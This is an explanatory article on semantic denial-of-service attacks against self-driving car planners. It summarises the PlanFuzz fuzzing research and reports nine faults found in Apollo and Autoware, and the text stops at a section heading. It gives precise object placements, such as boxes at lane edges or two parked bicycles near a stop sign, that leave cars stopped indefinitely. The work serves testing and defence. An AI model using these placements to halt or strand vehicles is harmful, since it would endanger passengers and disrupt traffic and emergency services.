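# Attacks that make self-driving cars stop or stall by exploiting cautious planning

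## How a self-driving car decides to stop and how that can be exploited

A self-driving car's software decides many times a second whether to keep going. When it cannot establish that the way ahead is safe, it normally stops the car. This prevents collisions, but it also means that someone who leaves harmless objects near the road may be able to halt the car or keep it from making a turn if the software misjudges them. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) named this kind of attack semantic denial of service and reported the first systematic search for the weaknesses behind it, which found nine in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems.

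The subject has become more practical since then. The robotaxi (driverless taxi) company Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

### From sensors to brakes

A robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a city street, and the light at the next crossing is green. A man stands still on the pavement near the crossing, looking at his phone.

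The classical design processes this scene through a chain of modules, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation module compares the data with a map to work out the car's position. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, which here includes one stationary pedestrian and his distance from the car. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, and in this case the man will most likely stay put, with a small chance that he steps out. The planning module plans a path for the car, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

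Planning usually has three layers, according to Wan and colleagues. Route planning has already picked the streets, and here the route goes straight on. The behavioural planner chooses a manoeuvre, such as keeping going, stopping or changing lane, based on the objects on the list. Trajectory planning turns that choice into a series of positions and speeds. If the behavioural planner chooses to proceed, the passenger notices nothing. If it chooses to stop, the trajectory planner plans a smooth deceleration, the controller applies the brakes, and the car stops at the green light because of the man reading his messages.

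In that second case, perception was right and the forecast was reasonable, but the rule the planner applied to them was wrong. Perhaps its safety margin, the extra distance it keeps between the car and an object, reached too far onto the pavement. The result is an unjustified stop, which means any stop, or failure to proceed or change lane, that ordinary driving norms do not call for.

Many newer systems have no separate behavioural planner. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to actuation with a single neural network. In 2022 Wan and colleagues could still set learned planners aside as experimental, but that judgement is now out of date. Many of these newer systems do keep some internal structure, though. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "end-to-end" for systems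 made of parts that are trained together around the final driving behaviour.

In Waymo's current design, one component fuses the sensor data into objects and numerical summaries, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). A separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). A refusal to proceed could therefore originate in more than one place. In an example Waymo gives, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route because a vehicle is on fire, even though the lanes may be physically clear. This caution is sensible, but it means that the gaps between objects will not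 always explain why a car held back.

It helps testers to define the planner by its job. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does this with the term "tactical function", which covers deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, choosing the speed and carrying out the manoeuvre, regardless of the kind of code used. By this definition, a learned system has a behavioural planner. Tests are needed to show whether it has the same faults as the hand-written planners that Wan and colleagues examined, because this can't be inferred from their results.

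### Why the default is to stop

A needless stop costs far less than a crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop costs an operator $50 and a fatal crash costs $500 million. An operator who compares only those two sums should stop the car whenever the chance of a fatal crash exceeds one in ten million. More generally, the threshold is *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a needless stop and *L* is the cost of a crash, so a larger *L* means the car should stop for a smaller chance of a crash.

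Wan and colleagues hypothesize that companies make their commercial planners as conservative as possible, because a single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits, a ruined reputation and the suspension or sale of the business, even if the driving system was not the main cause. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. They had no access to commercial code, so for commercial fleets they infer this from the companies' incentives and from videos of overcautious robotaxis.

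Errors well short of a fatality also have serious consequences. In November 2026 California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its robotaxis for a software update, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The obvious lesson for an engineer is to make the next version hold back sooner in situations like the roadblock.

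The sum above assumes that needless stops are rare and scattered, which is reasonable when they come from chance arrangements of street furniture. But an attacker can make them frequent and choose where they happen, and then *c* is no longer small.

### When the car cannot go on

Engineers and regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The term also appears in the standard taxonomy of driving automation from SAE, the engineers' association. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), SAE's term covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

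The minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway, which might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, and a slow urban shuttle with damaged forward lidar, which might stop where it is. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The drafting papers use the term "mitigated" risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the guidance lists the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot as possible stopping places, so a car stopped in live traffic can still meet the definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 SAE proposal, which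 notes that the regulatory text doesn't require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place.

A more important gap here is that the fallback may never start. BSI's examples of why a trip might end are mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, departure from the conditions the system was built for, and a human driver who does not respond. A planner that wrongly classes a clear lane as blocked does not fit neatly into any of these, because no component has failed and the software is waiting for the lane to clear.

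In remote assistance, staff elsewhere advise a driverless car that is stuck or cannot work out how to proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and sends a question to a staff member, who confirms which lane is closed. Staff can also tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but the driving software stays in control and can reject the advice. Waymo says remote staff do not watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet.

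Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a travel lane, but had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

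Outsiders can't easily judge how well remote assistance protects against deliberate stops. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot estimate how much spare capacity there is if many cars need help at once. Remote staff can also give wrong advice. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo also acknowledges that, even with advice, a car may stay stopped until a roadside crew retrieves it manually.

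### What semantic denial of service is

Wan and colleagues define semantic denial of service as causing the behavioural planner to replace a normal driving decision with an overly conservative one, so that the trip fails or is seriously set back. A slight hesitation at a junction does not qualify. They focus on two forms. In the first, the car makes an emergency stop or a permanent stop, meaning one that the software will not end by itself while the scene stays the same. In the second, the car gives up a turn or lane change that its route requires. It keeps moving but may never reach its destination, so a count of stationary cars would miss this form.

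The term "denial of service" comes from computer security, where it usually means flooding a server with traffic until legitimate users cannot get through. Here the only input is the street as the car's own sensors record it, and the attacker sends the car no data.

Generic monitoring tools can catch a program that crashes, hangs or corrupts its memory. A planner with a semantic fault, however, runs to completion and returns a valid output, "stop", which is wrong only as a driving decision. The cause may be a coding mistake or a deliberate design choice that was too cautious. A log with no errors therefore gives an assessor little evidence that the planner is free of such faults.

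Semantic denial of service uses objects that a human driver would pass without hesitation. Blocking the road, for example by dragging a skip into the lane, doesn't count, because a careful human driver would also stop, so the car's stop reveals no fault in the planner. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its 2026 tests for automated valet parking. The car must stop for an object on its intended path and continue once the object is gone, while for an object beside the path it must react "proportionately" and adapt its speed. The distinction is less strict than it looks, because the procedure for the second test allows for a car that has stopped and has the tester remove the object.

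### The assumed attacker

Wan and colleagues deliberately assume a weak attacker, who cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors and can only add ordinary things to the surroundings: cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a car that someone drives, a pedestrian on the pavement. Their placement and movement must also follow traffic law and driving norms, so that they look innocent to a passer-by. Attackers who feed false signals to the sensors could do more, but they need equipment and expertise, and the phantom obstacles they create pose separate diagnostic problems.

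The finding is stronger because almost anybody could meet the requirements for the attack. However, Wan and colleagues searched for faults with full access to the source code, as a developer would. Outsiders can also read the code for Apollo and Autoware, but to attack a commercial fleet they would have to find out by trial and error which harmless scenes make the cars stop or stall.

The same faults can occur without an attacker, because people leave boxes and bicycles by the road every day. Wan and colleagues therefore count them as safety or robustness problems too. They also treat them as a security matter because an attacker can choose when and where to put down a box, including on a motorway exit ramp or outside a fire station, but can't move a building or create fog. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a sharp stop on such a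 ramp ended in a rear-end collision. This result is one reason people disagree about how severe these faults are.

Wan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be a rival company that wants to damage a competitor's service and reputation or, by analogy with attacks on the internet, people with political or financial aims who want to jam a city's traffic. They document no attacker who acted on any of these motives, but the faults are worth fixing even without one because the same scenes arise by accident.

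### How testers look for such faults

Nobody can test every arrangement of objects on every street, so the search has to be automatic. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs software on many altered inputs and keeps those that bring it closer to a fault. A traditional fuzzer might flip bits in a file until the program reading it crashes. PlanFuzz, a tool built by Wan and colleagues, alters driving scenes instead. It moves an obstacle or adds a pedestrian, runs the planner, and makes new scenes from the ones that came closest to changing the planner's decision.

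A fuzzer needs a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a run shows a fault. This rule is trivial for program crashes and fairly easy to state for collisions, but it is hard to state for needless stops because most stops are correct. A rule for needless stops has to specify when driving on would have been safe, in terms that a computer can check from the positions and movements of the objects.

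The last tool is closed-loop simulation, in which the car's decisions change what it encounters next. Open-loop simulation instead replays recorded data. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Open-loop runs are quick and can show when a planner's output changes from "go" to "stop", but not whether the stop is permanent, because the recorded car drives past the obstacle regardless of the planner's output. In a closed-loop run, the simulated car brakes to a stop with the same boxes still in front of it, and the tester can keep the simulation running to see whether the car ever pulls away.

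## Building a test for unjustified stops

To search for unjustified stops, PlanFuzz needs a rule for recognising one, scenes where the rule applies, and a measure of how close each scene came to causing a fault. A short routine from Apollo 5.0, which checks whether the lane has enough room for the car, shows why all three are hard to get.

### Apollo's check for room in the lane

In the simplified version that Wan and colleagues published, the routine measures sideways positions from the centre of the lane, negative to the left and positive to the right. At a given point along the road, it starts with the edges of the lane as the limits of the drivable space. Then it checks each stationary object near that point. If an object's centre is left of the lane's centre, the routine adds a safety margin of 0.4 m to the position of the object's right-hand side. If the result is further in than the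 current left limit, it becomes the new left limit. The routine does the same in mirror image for objects on the right. If the space between the final limits is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 m wide by default, the routine treats the lane as blocked.

Suppose the lane is 2.7 m wide, so that its edges are at −1.35 m and 1.35 m. With nothing beside the lane, the space is 2.7 m and the car can proceed. Now suppose that a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. Neither box is in the lane, but the margins around them are:

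- left limit: −1.35 + 0.4 = −0.95 m
- right limit: 1.35 − 0.4 = 0.95 m
- space between them: 1.9 m

This is less than 2.11 m, so the empty lane counts as blocked. The car can't change lanes on a single-lane road, so it stops, and it stays stopped because the boxes don't move.

For objects that touch the edges of a lane of width *w*, the fault occurs when

*w* − (2 × 0.4) < 2.11, which means *w* < 2.91 m.

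In general, the threshold is the width of the car plus twice the margin, and few roads are this narrow. *Lane Width*, a Federal Highway Administration guide, summarises US design standards in which lanes are 2.7 to 3.6 m wide on local roads, 3.0 to 3.6 m on larger urban streets and 3.6 m on freeways. A 3.0 m lane with a box at each edge leaves 2.2 m, and the car passes the check with 9 cm to spare. The fault therefore affects only the narrowest local streets.

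The boxes must also be close to the lane. If they stand at distances *g*₁ and *g*₂ from its edges, both under 0.4 m, the space is *w* + *g*₁ + *g*₂ − 0.8. In a 2.7 m lane, the two gaps must add up to less than 0.21 m. One box alone can't cause the fault, because it leaves 2.3 m. A search that places boxes on a street at random will rarely put two of them in such narrow strips near the same point along the road.

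The stop seems unjustified. A 2.11 m car in the middle of a 2.7 m lane would have just under 30 cm between it and each box. A careful driver might slow down, but probably wouldn't wait for someone to move the boxes. A 40 cm margin is reasonable as a preference, but the routine wrongly makes it a requirement at every speed, even for objects outside the lane.

### A rule for when the car should keep going

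Wan and colleagues start from a property that looks simple:

SafeToDrive → not Stop

If it is safe to drive, the planner must not stop. But the planner's input doesn't include whether it is safe to drive, and the tester can't rely on the planner's own judgement because the test is meant to examine that judgement.

A planning invariant replaces "safe to drive" with explicit conditions on nearby objects. It has three parts: a driving scenario, the conditions on the objects, and the manoeuvre that the planner must not abandon if all the conditions hold. For a car following its lane, the invariant is that the planner must not stop if every stationary object is off the road, every other vehicle is either following the car or keeping to a different lane, and every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it. If *O* is the set of objects and *C*(*x*) is the condition for object *x*, the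 formula is:

(*C*(*x*) holds for every *x* in *O*) → not Stop

The condition *C*(*x*) depends on the type of object. In the table, *W* is the width of the lane.

| Object | Condition | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | It is completely off the road | Every point of its outline is more than *W*/2 from the centre of the nearest lane |
| Vehicle | It follows the car, or it drives in another lane | Following: it is in the same lane, further back than a safe following distance, no faster than the car, and stays in the lane. Otherwise: it is in a different lane and stays there |
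| Pedestrian | They stand off the road, or walk off the road without heading towards it | Standing: as for a stationary object. Walking: every point of the outline stays more than *W*/2 from the lane's centre along the whole predicted path, and *h* · *d* < 0 |

In the last row, *h* is the pedestrian's walking direction and *d* is the direction towards the lane. Their inner product *h* · *d* is negative when the pedestrian is moving away from the lane. It is zero when the pedestrian walks exactly parallel to the road, which fails the condition as written, although PlanFuzz does generate such pedestrians. A tester who rebuilds the rule has to decide whether to allow zero.

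Both boxes in the running example meet the condition for stationary objects. Nothing else is in the scene, so the left side of the formula is true and the planner must not stop. Apollo 5.0 stops, which breaks the invariant.

Wan and colleagues wrote invariants for eight scenarios: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lane, borrowing the oncoming lane to get past an obstruction, crossing three kinds of junction, and parking. Most of the conditions are the same across scenarios. The main differences are which lanes must be clear and which manoeuvre the planner must complete. When the car changes lane, for example, other vehicles must also stay out of the lane it is moving into, and the planner must finish the change.

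The formula will miss some unjustified stops. If a corner of one box sticks out 1 cm over the lane's edge, the invariant no longer applies, so PlanFuzz can't report a fault whatever the planner does, even though most drivers would steer past that corner. Wan and colleagues chose narrow conditions on purpose, drawing on common driving norms such as those in California's driver handbook, so the stops the rule does catch should be hard to defend.

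### What "no false positives" means

Wan and colleagues checked each fault by hand and reported that PlanFuzz produced no false positives, noting that the tool's own checker had also confirmed every fault. But the checker applies the planning invariant, so it confirms only that the planner gave up a manoeuvre while the invariant's conditions held. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the conditions are right, and the same researchers wrote the conditions and judged the results.

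This hardly matters for the two boxes, because few people would defend a car that waits indefinitely at an empty lane. Pedestrian cases are harder to judge. The condition for a walking pedestrian includes their direction, but the condition for someone standing still depends only on where they are. The man who stood on the pavement looking at his phone meets it, but so does a child at the kerb who is facing the road and about to run after a ball. Traffic codes also differ on when a driver must give way to someone waiting at a crossing, so the same stop could be an error in one country and correct in another.

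The condition for vehicles has a similar gap. A lorry in the next lane meets the condition as long as it stays in that lane, even if its wheels are almost on the line. Many human drivers would stay behind such a lorry rather than drive alongside it.

These objections are weaker than they first appear, because the lane-following formula rules out only stopping. A planner that slowed to walking pace beside the child, the lorry or the boxes would still satisfy it. The objections would be much stronger against a rule that required the car to maintain its speed.

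An assessor should therefore take "no false positives" to mean "none relative to these conditions", and the published result should include the conditions. It would also help to agree on them before the test with someone other than the developer, because people may be tempted to redefine a norm after a planner has broken it.

### Generating scenes to which the rule applies

A scene is useless to this test if one of its objects breaks the conditions, because the planner may then stop without violating the invariant. Choosing only permitted positions from the start is difficult in practice because real road edges curve and zigzag, and because the permitted area depends on where the car plans to go. PlanFuzz therefore generates objects without regard to the conditions and then corrects any that break them.

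PlanFuzz starts from a recorded moment of ordinary driving and adds objects at random within 80 m of the car. Each object has a type and a plausible size. For example, stationary objects measure between 0.5 and 2 m in each dimension, and pedestrians are 1.8 m tall and walk at up to 1.4 m/s. If a new object breaks a condition, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted position, so a box that lands in the lane ends up just beside it. PlanFuzz then gives the moving objects speeds and paths that obey traffic rules as well as the conditions.

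In later rounds, PlanFuzz alters the objects in the most promising scenes and swaps objects between them. This calls for a different kind of correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box 0.5 m wide has its centre 1.8 m to the left of the centre of a 2.7 m lane, and a random change shifts it 0.9 m to the right. Its centre is now at −0.9 m, which puts part of the box in the lane. Moving it back to the nearest permitted position would undo most of the change. PlanFuzz instead carries it on in the same direction by the width of the road plus the width of the box:

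−0.9 + (2.7 + 0.5) = 2.3 m

The box is now off the road on the right, at the same distance along the road as before. This lets the search explore both sides of the road while each scene keeps most of the features that made its parent promising.

PlanFuzz keeps the weather, the road layout and the car's own speed fixed because the assumed attacker cannot control them. It also restores the planner's internal memory before each run. A planner carries information from one decision to the next, so without this reset an earlier scene might cause a stop.

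PlanFuzz passes the true type, size and position of every object directly to the planner, bypassing the cameras, lidar and perception software. If perception wrongly placed one of the boxes 20 cm inside the lane, the planner might be right to stop, and the error would be in perception. When the positions are true, a broken invariant suggests a fault in the planner. But the result does not show whether real sensors and real boxes would produce the same list of objects, which can only be tested with the complete driving system.

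Each run also produces only one decision, so a tester still has to use closed-loop simulation or study the code to show that a stop is permanent.

### Steering the search

PlanFuzz has to select promising scenes to keep, but the planner's output is little help. It is "go" for almost every scene and changes to "stop" only once the search has succeeded. Until then, the output is the same whether a scene misses the fault by 5 cm or 50 m.

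Wan and colleagues took their solution from *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, in which Böhme, Pham and colleagues steer a fuzzer towards chosen places in a program. The tester marks the places in the planner's code that would break the invariant if they ran, such as the instruction that creates a stop decision. In the running example, this is the line that declares the lane blocked. PlanFuzz analyses the code to find every comparison that affects whether the program reaches that line, then records the numbers being compared each time the planner runs.

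In the lane check, the width comparison (is the space narrower than the car?) directly controls whether the program reaches the marked line. The side comparison (is this object left of centre?) affects this indirectly by determining which limit the object can move.

PlanFuzz calculates two quantities for each comparison. The control-flow distance *F* counts the steps of program control between the comparison and the marked line, which is 1 for the width comparison and 2 for the side comparison. PlanFuzz can calculate *F* before the search begins, but *F* does not help much by itself, because moving a box a little closer rarely changes which lines of code run.

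The data-flow distance *G* supplies the missing detail. It measures how close a comparison came to going the other way. For comparisons like the width comparison, where PlanFuzz knows which outcome leads towards the marked line, the formula is:

*G* = *n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *m* / *M*

Here *n*₁ is the number of times the comparison had the outcome that leads towards the marked line, and *n*₂ is the number of times it did not. The value *m* is the smallest difference between the two compared numbers during this run, and *M* is the largest difference found so far in the search. If the program never reached the comparison, *G* is 1.

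For the side comparison, PlanFuzz cannot tell which outcome is nearer to the fault. It calculates *m*/*M* separately for each outcome and averages the two values, weighted by how often each outcome occurred. The overall distance for a scene is then:

*D* = Σ *F* × *G* (comparisons linked to the marked line by control alone) + *c* × Σ *F* × *G* (comparisons linked to it through data)

The constant *c* gives less weight to the indirect comparisons, since they are less reliable guides. PlanFuzz keeps the scenes with the smallest *D*.

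To illustrate the effect with invented settings, suppose the lane is 2.7 m wide and each box is 0.5 m wide. The left-hand box stays against the edge of the lane while the right-hand box moves closer. The value of *c* is 0.1, and *M* is 0.59 m for the width comparison and 10 m for both outcomes of the side comparison.

| Gap between right-hand box and lane | Space found | Planner's output | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
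| 2.0 m | 2.30 m | go | 0.37 |
| 0.5 m | 2.30 m | go | 0.36 |
| 0.3 m | 2.20 m | go | 0.19 |
| 0.1 m | 2.00 m | stop | 0.03 |

At a gap of 0.3 m, for example, the space exceeds the width of the car by 0.09 m, so the width comparison contributes 1 × 0.09/0.59 = 0.153. The centres of the boxes are 1.6 m and 1.9 m from the centre of the lane, so the side comparison contributes 0.1 × 2 × (0.16 + 0.19)/2 = 0.035. The total is 0.188. At a gap of 0.1 m, the space no longer exceeds the width of the car, so *n*₂ is zero and only the small contribution from the side comparison remains.

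The planner's output is the same in the first three rows, so a search that relied on it could not rank a gap of 0.3 m above one of 2.0 m. *D* falls at every step, though only slightly between 2.0 m and 0.5 m. Over that range the box's margin does not yet reach into the lane, so the space stays at 2.30 m and only the side comparison changes. The indirect comparisons are therefore useful even at a tenth of the weight, because they lead the search to move the box towards the lane until the width comparison starts to change.

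Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison on Apollo's own check. They fixed one object beside the left edge of the lane, 15 m ahead of the car, and moved a second object around. The measure used by earlier tools changed only when the planner's decision changed, while their own measure shrank as the second object approached the positions that trigger the fault.

This kind of steering requires access to source code with comparisons that a tool can read. A neural network planner has no line of code that checks whether the space is narrower than the car. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradient instead, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, but they did not try this. The planning invariants and the method of generating objects do not depend on how the planner works inside, so they should carry over to learned planners more easily.

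### What the tester has to supply

PlanFuzz starts from recordings of normal driving. Wan and colleagues made 40 in a driving simulator, five for each of the eight scenarios, and used every planning decision in them as a separate starting point, or seed.

Wan and colleagues give the total number of these seeds as 11,912 in their introduction but 28,789 in their evaluation (9,676 for Apollo and 19,113 for Autoware). The larger figure is probably about right, because the counts for individual recordings in the extended version of the paper add up to 28,880.

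Either total makes the test look more varied than it was. Apollo's planner made about ten decisions a second in these recordings and Autoware's about ninety, so neighbouring seeds show almost the same scene. The number of recordings, 40, better indicates how much driving the test covered. Autoware accounts for two-thirds of the seeds but ran only in the ten recordings of lane following, so the test did not cover its behaviour at junctions.

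Whether PlanFuzz finds a fault can depend on the choice of recordings. The straight single-lane roads in the set were 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5 m wide, and only the narrowest is below the 2.91 m threshold for the lane check. PlanFuzz never alters the road, so it could not have found this fault if every recording had come from a road wider than 2.91 m.

The tester also has to write the invariants and mark the relevant places in the code. Wan and colleagues report that this manual work took fewer than 50 lines and less than an hour. A co-author who already knew the planning code well did it, so an outside assessor would probably take longer. Developers write the invariants once for each scenario and can reuse them when the software changes.

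### How much each part contributes

Wan and colleagues found nine distinct faults with PlanFuzz, counting two faults as distinct only if different decision logic caused them. To measure what each part of the tool contributes, they ran four versions of the search on the seeds that had led to these faults. The first was the full tool. The second replaced the guidance with random sampling, and the third kept the guidance but no longer corrected objects that broke the conditions. The fourth was Protobuf-mutator, a general-purpose fuzzer that alters structured data without using any information about roads or planners. They ran each version ten times per seed, for 24 hours each time.

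The table shows the average time to find a fault. The last column is derived from the times that Wan and colleagues report for each fault.

| Version | All nine faults | Lane-check fault | Other eight faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PlanFuzz | 46 s | 165 s | 32 s |
| Without guidance | 208 s | 1,278 s | 74 s |
| Without rule-aware objects | 165 s | 276 s | 151 s |
| General-purpose fuzzer | none in 24 hours | not found | none in 24 hours |

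For eight of the nine faults, removing the rule-aware objects slowed the search more than removing the guidance did. Averaged over all nine, the search took 4.5 times as long without guidance and 3.6 times as long without rule-aware objects, but the lane-check fault accounts for most of the 208-second average without guidance.

The geometry of the lane check probably explains this. Two boxes have to be in the right place at the same time, with gaps that total less than 21 cm. Random sampling seldom produces this arrangement, but a guided search can move the boxes into place step by step. Faults that can be triggered from more positions are easier to find by chance, as long as the search doesn't spend time on scenes where stopping is justified.

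Removing either the guidance or the rule-aware objects slowed the tool, but it still found all nine faults within 24 hours. The slowdown was statistically significant for seven faults without guidance and for eight without rule-aware objects. Only the general-purpose fuzzer, which had neither, found nothing. These results support a weaker claim than Wan and colleagues' conclusion that both parts are necessary.

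Assessors who cannot see a company's source code can't use the guidance, but they could still test the planner with random scenes that respect the invariants. In this experiment, such scenes were enough to find every fault and took less than three minutes longer on average. The company would have to provide a way to feed objects to the planner and read its decisions.

However, the experiment favours the full tool because it used only seeds from which that tool had already found a fault. It therefore measures how quickly each version finds known faults again, and cannot reveal a fault that random sampling would have found but the guided search missed. The times also exclude searching the thousands of seeds that produce no fault, which is most of a tester's work with an unfamiliar planner.

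A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a planner is sound. PlanFuzz ends a run when its best distance has not improved for 100 generations, and by then it may be stuck on scenes that are closer to a fault than similar scenes but still far from one. When it succeeds, it returns individual scenes rather than the full range of dangerous positions. A few lines of algebra give that range for the lane check, but more complicated planning code rarely allows this, so a developer who has fixed the reported scenes still needs to search again around them.

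## What the test found in Apollo and Autoware

PlanFuzz found seven faults in Apollo and two in Autoware.AI 1.14.0. All seven Apollo faults appear in both versions that Wan and colleagues tested, 3.0 and 5.0.

| Manoeuvre | Object | Mistaken inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following (Apollo) | Stationary objects beside the lane | The lane is too narrow for the car | Permanent stop |
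| Lane following (Autoware) | Stationary objects beside the lane | No path past them leaves enough room | Permanent stop |
| Lane following (Autoware) | Vehicles driving in neighbouring lanes | Their paths conflict with the car's | Emergency stop |
| Junction with traffic lights (Apollo) | Pedestrian standing off the road | The pedestrian is in the car's way | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights (Apollo) | Pedestrian walking away from the junction | The pedestrian is heading into the car's way | Emergency stop |
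| Junction with stop signs (Apollo) | Parked bicycles off the road | They arrived first and are waiting their turn | Permanent stop |
| Lane changing (Apollo) | Car following in the same lane | It occupies the target lane | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
| Lane borrowing (Apollo) | Object in front of a parked vehicle | The parked vehicle is in a queue and will move | Permanent stop |
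| Lane borrowing (Apollo) | Stationary objects off the road | They block the car's view | Permanent stop |

Wan and colleagues count seven faults that can cause a permanent stop, one more than the table shows. The seventh involves a walking pedestrian, who soon leaves. The car then stays stopped only if other moving objects keep arriving, so the stop isn't permanent in the sense used here.

The test covered Autoware only in lane following, so its lower count doesn't mean that its planner is sounder. In Apollo, PlanFuzz found no vulnerabilities in parking or at junctions without signs or signals, but each of those scenarios had only five recordings.

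### Lane following

Apollo's fault here is its lane check, which uses a fixed 0.4 m margin. Autoware has the same flaw in a different form, with a margin three times as large.

Autoware's planner draws a set of parallel candidate paths, some shifted to the left or right of the lane's centre. For each path, it measures the sideways distance to every point on an object's outline. It rules the path out if any point up to 35 m ahead lies within this distance:

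*D* = (car width / 2) + 1.2 m

If no path remains, the car stops.

For a car 2.11 m wide, *D* is 2.255 m. Suppose a box stands at each edge of a 3.5 m lane, so that both are 1.75 m from the centre. The central path fails because both boxes are too close. Moving the path to the left takes it away from the right-hand box but brings it closer to the left-hand one. If *h* is the distance from the lane's centre to each box and *y* is the sideways shift of the path, the path survives only if

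*h* + *y* > *D* and *h* − *y* > *D*, which means |*y*| < *h* − *D*.

Here *h* − *D* is −0.505 m, so no shift can work, however many candidate paths the planner generates between the boxes. With only the right-hand box, the planner could use a path shifted at least 0.505 m to the left, and the car would still be inside the lane with about 19 cm to spare.

For boxes at the lane's edges, the fault occurs in any lane up to 2 × *D* (4.51 m) wide. Wan and colleagues give a limit of 4.35 m, which corresponds to a car 1.95 m wide. A standard US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide, well below both limits, so this fault affects ordinary roads as well as the narrow streets where Apollo's lane check fails.

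The code also combines the effects of objects that the car would pass at different times. Once an object rules out a path, the path stays ruled out, even if the object that rules out the remaining paths is much further along the road. A driver could pass the two objects one after the other, but the planner treats them as if they were side by side.

Autoware's other fault is in how it applies the 1.2 m margin to moving vehicles. In the simplified code that Wan and colleagues published, the planner compares every point on another vehicle's predicted path with every point on a candidate path. It rejects the candidate if any two points are too close, without checking whether the two vehicles would be there at the same time. Vehicles on both sides can therefore cause the planner to reject every path, even while they stay in their own lanes.

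This fault probably depends more on lane width. Wan and colleagues do not specify which part of the other vehicle the planner measures from. If it measures from the near side of a vehicle 2.06 m wide in the middle of its lane, the margin reaches the car's central path only when *w* − 1.03 < 2.255, that is, when lanes are narrower than about 3.3 m.

### Junctions

At a four-way stop, drivers take turns in the order in which they arrived. Apollo keeps a list of the road users that got there first and waits until all of them have left. It adds an object to the list if:

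- it is a vehicle or a bicycle
- the nearest lane is within 5 m
- that lane has a stop sign
- the object is close enough to the stop line.

The 5 m threshold causes the fault. Apollo measures it from the centre of the lane, and even a 3.6 m lane extends only 1.8 m from its centre. The rule therefore applies to bicycles up to 3.2 m outside such a lane, including those parked on the pavement, and Apollo waits for them to take their turn.

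The parked bicycle differs from a car waiting its turn because it has no rider and is off the road. The rule doesn't check for a rider, and its wide threshold discards most of the information about position. Ignoring everything stationary would not solve this, because the waiting car is stationary too.

Apollo has a safeguard that lets the car proceed after a set time if only one vehicle or bicycle remains on the list. It doesn't work when two bicycles are parked there, and people often park bicycles together. This fault may be the most likely of the nine to occur without an attacker, since it needs no narrow lane or unusual behaviour.

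The two pedestrian faults occur where the car has to drive over a pedestrian crossing. Apollo measures the shortest distance between a stationary pedestrian and the car's planned path, and stops the car if that distance is below a threshold. Wan and colleagues found that the threshold is large enough to include people who are off the road, but they do not give its value. As with the child at the kerb, a short wait could be reasonable, but it is harder to justify a car that never tries to proceed while the person stays there.

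For someone who is walking, Apollo checks two things: whether the person is within a set sideways distance of the car's route, and whether they are getting closer to the car. The second check uses an inner product:

*v* · *r* > 0

Here *v* is the pedestrian's velocity and *r* is the direction from the pedestrian to the car. The result is positive when the pedestrian's movement reduces the distance between them.

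But someone can get closer to the car without entering its path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian has just finished crossing and is 20 m ahead of the car and 3 m to the right of its route. They walk back along the pavement in the car's direction at 1.3 m/s while drifting away from the road at 0.2 m/s. Then

*v* · *r* = (0.2 × −3) + (−1.3 × −20) = 25.4.

Apollo stops for a person who is moving away from the road because the inner product of the person's direction and the car's direction is positive. The planning invariant classifies this person correctly because it takes the inner product with the lane's direction instead.

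The sign can also change suddenly when a pedestrian turns, which may leave the car so little room that it has to brake hard. Apollo treats unidentified moving objects as pedestrians, so the same error can affect things other than people.

### Changing and borrowing lanes

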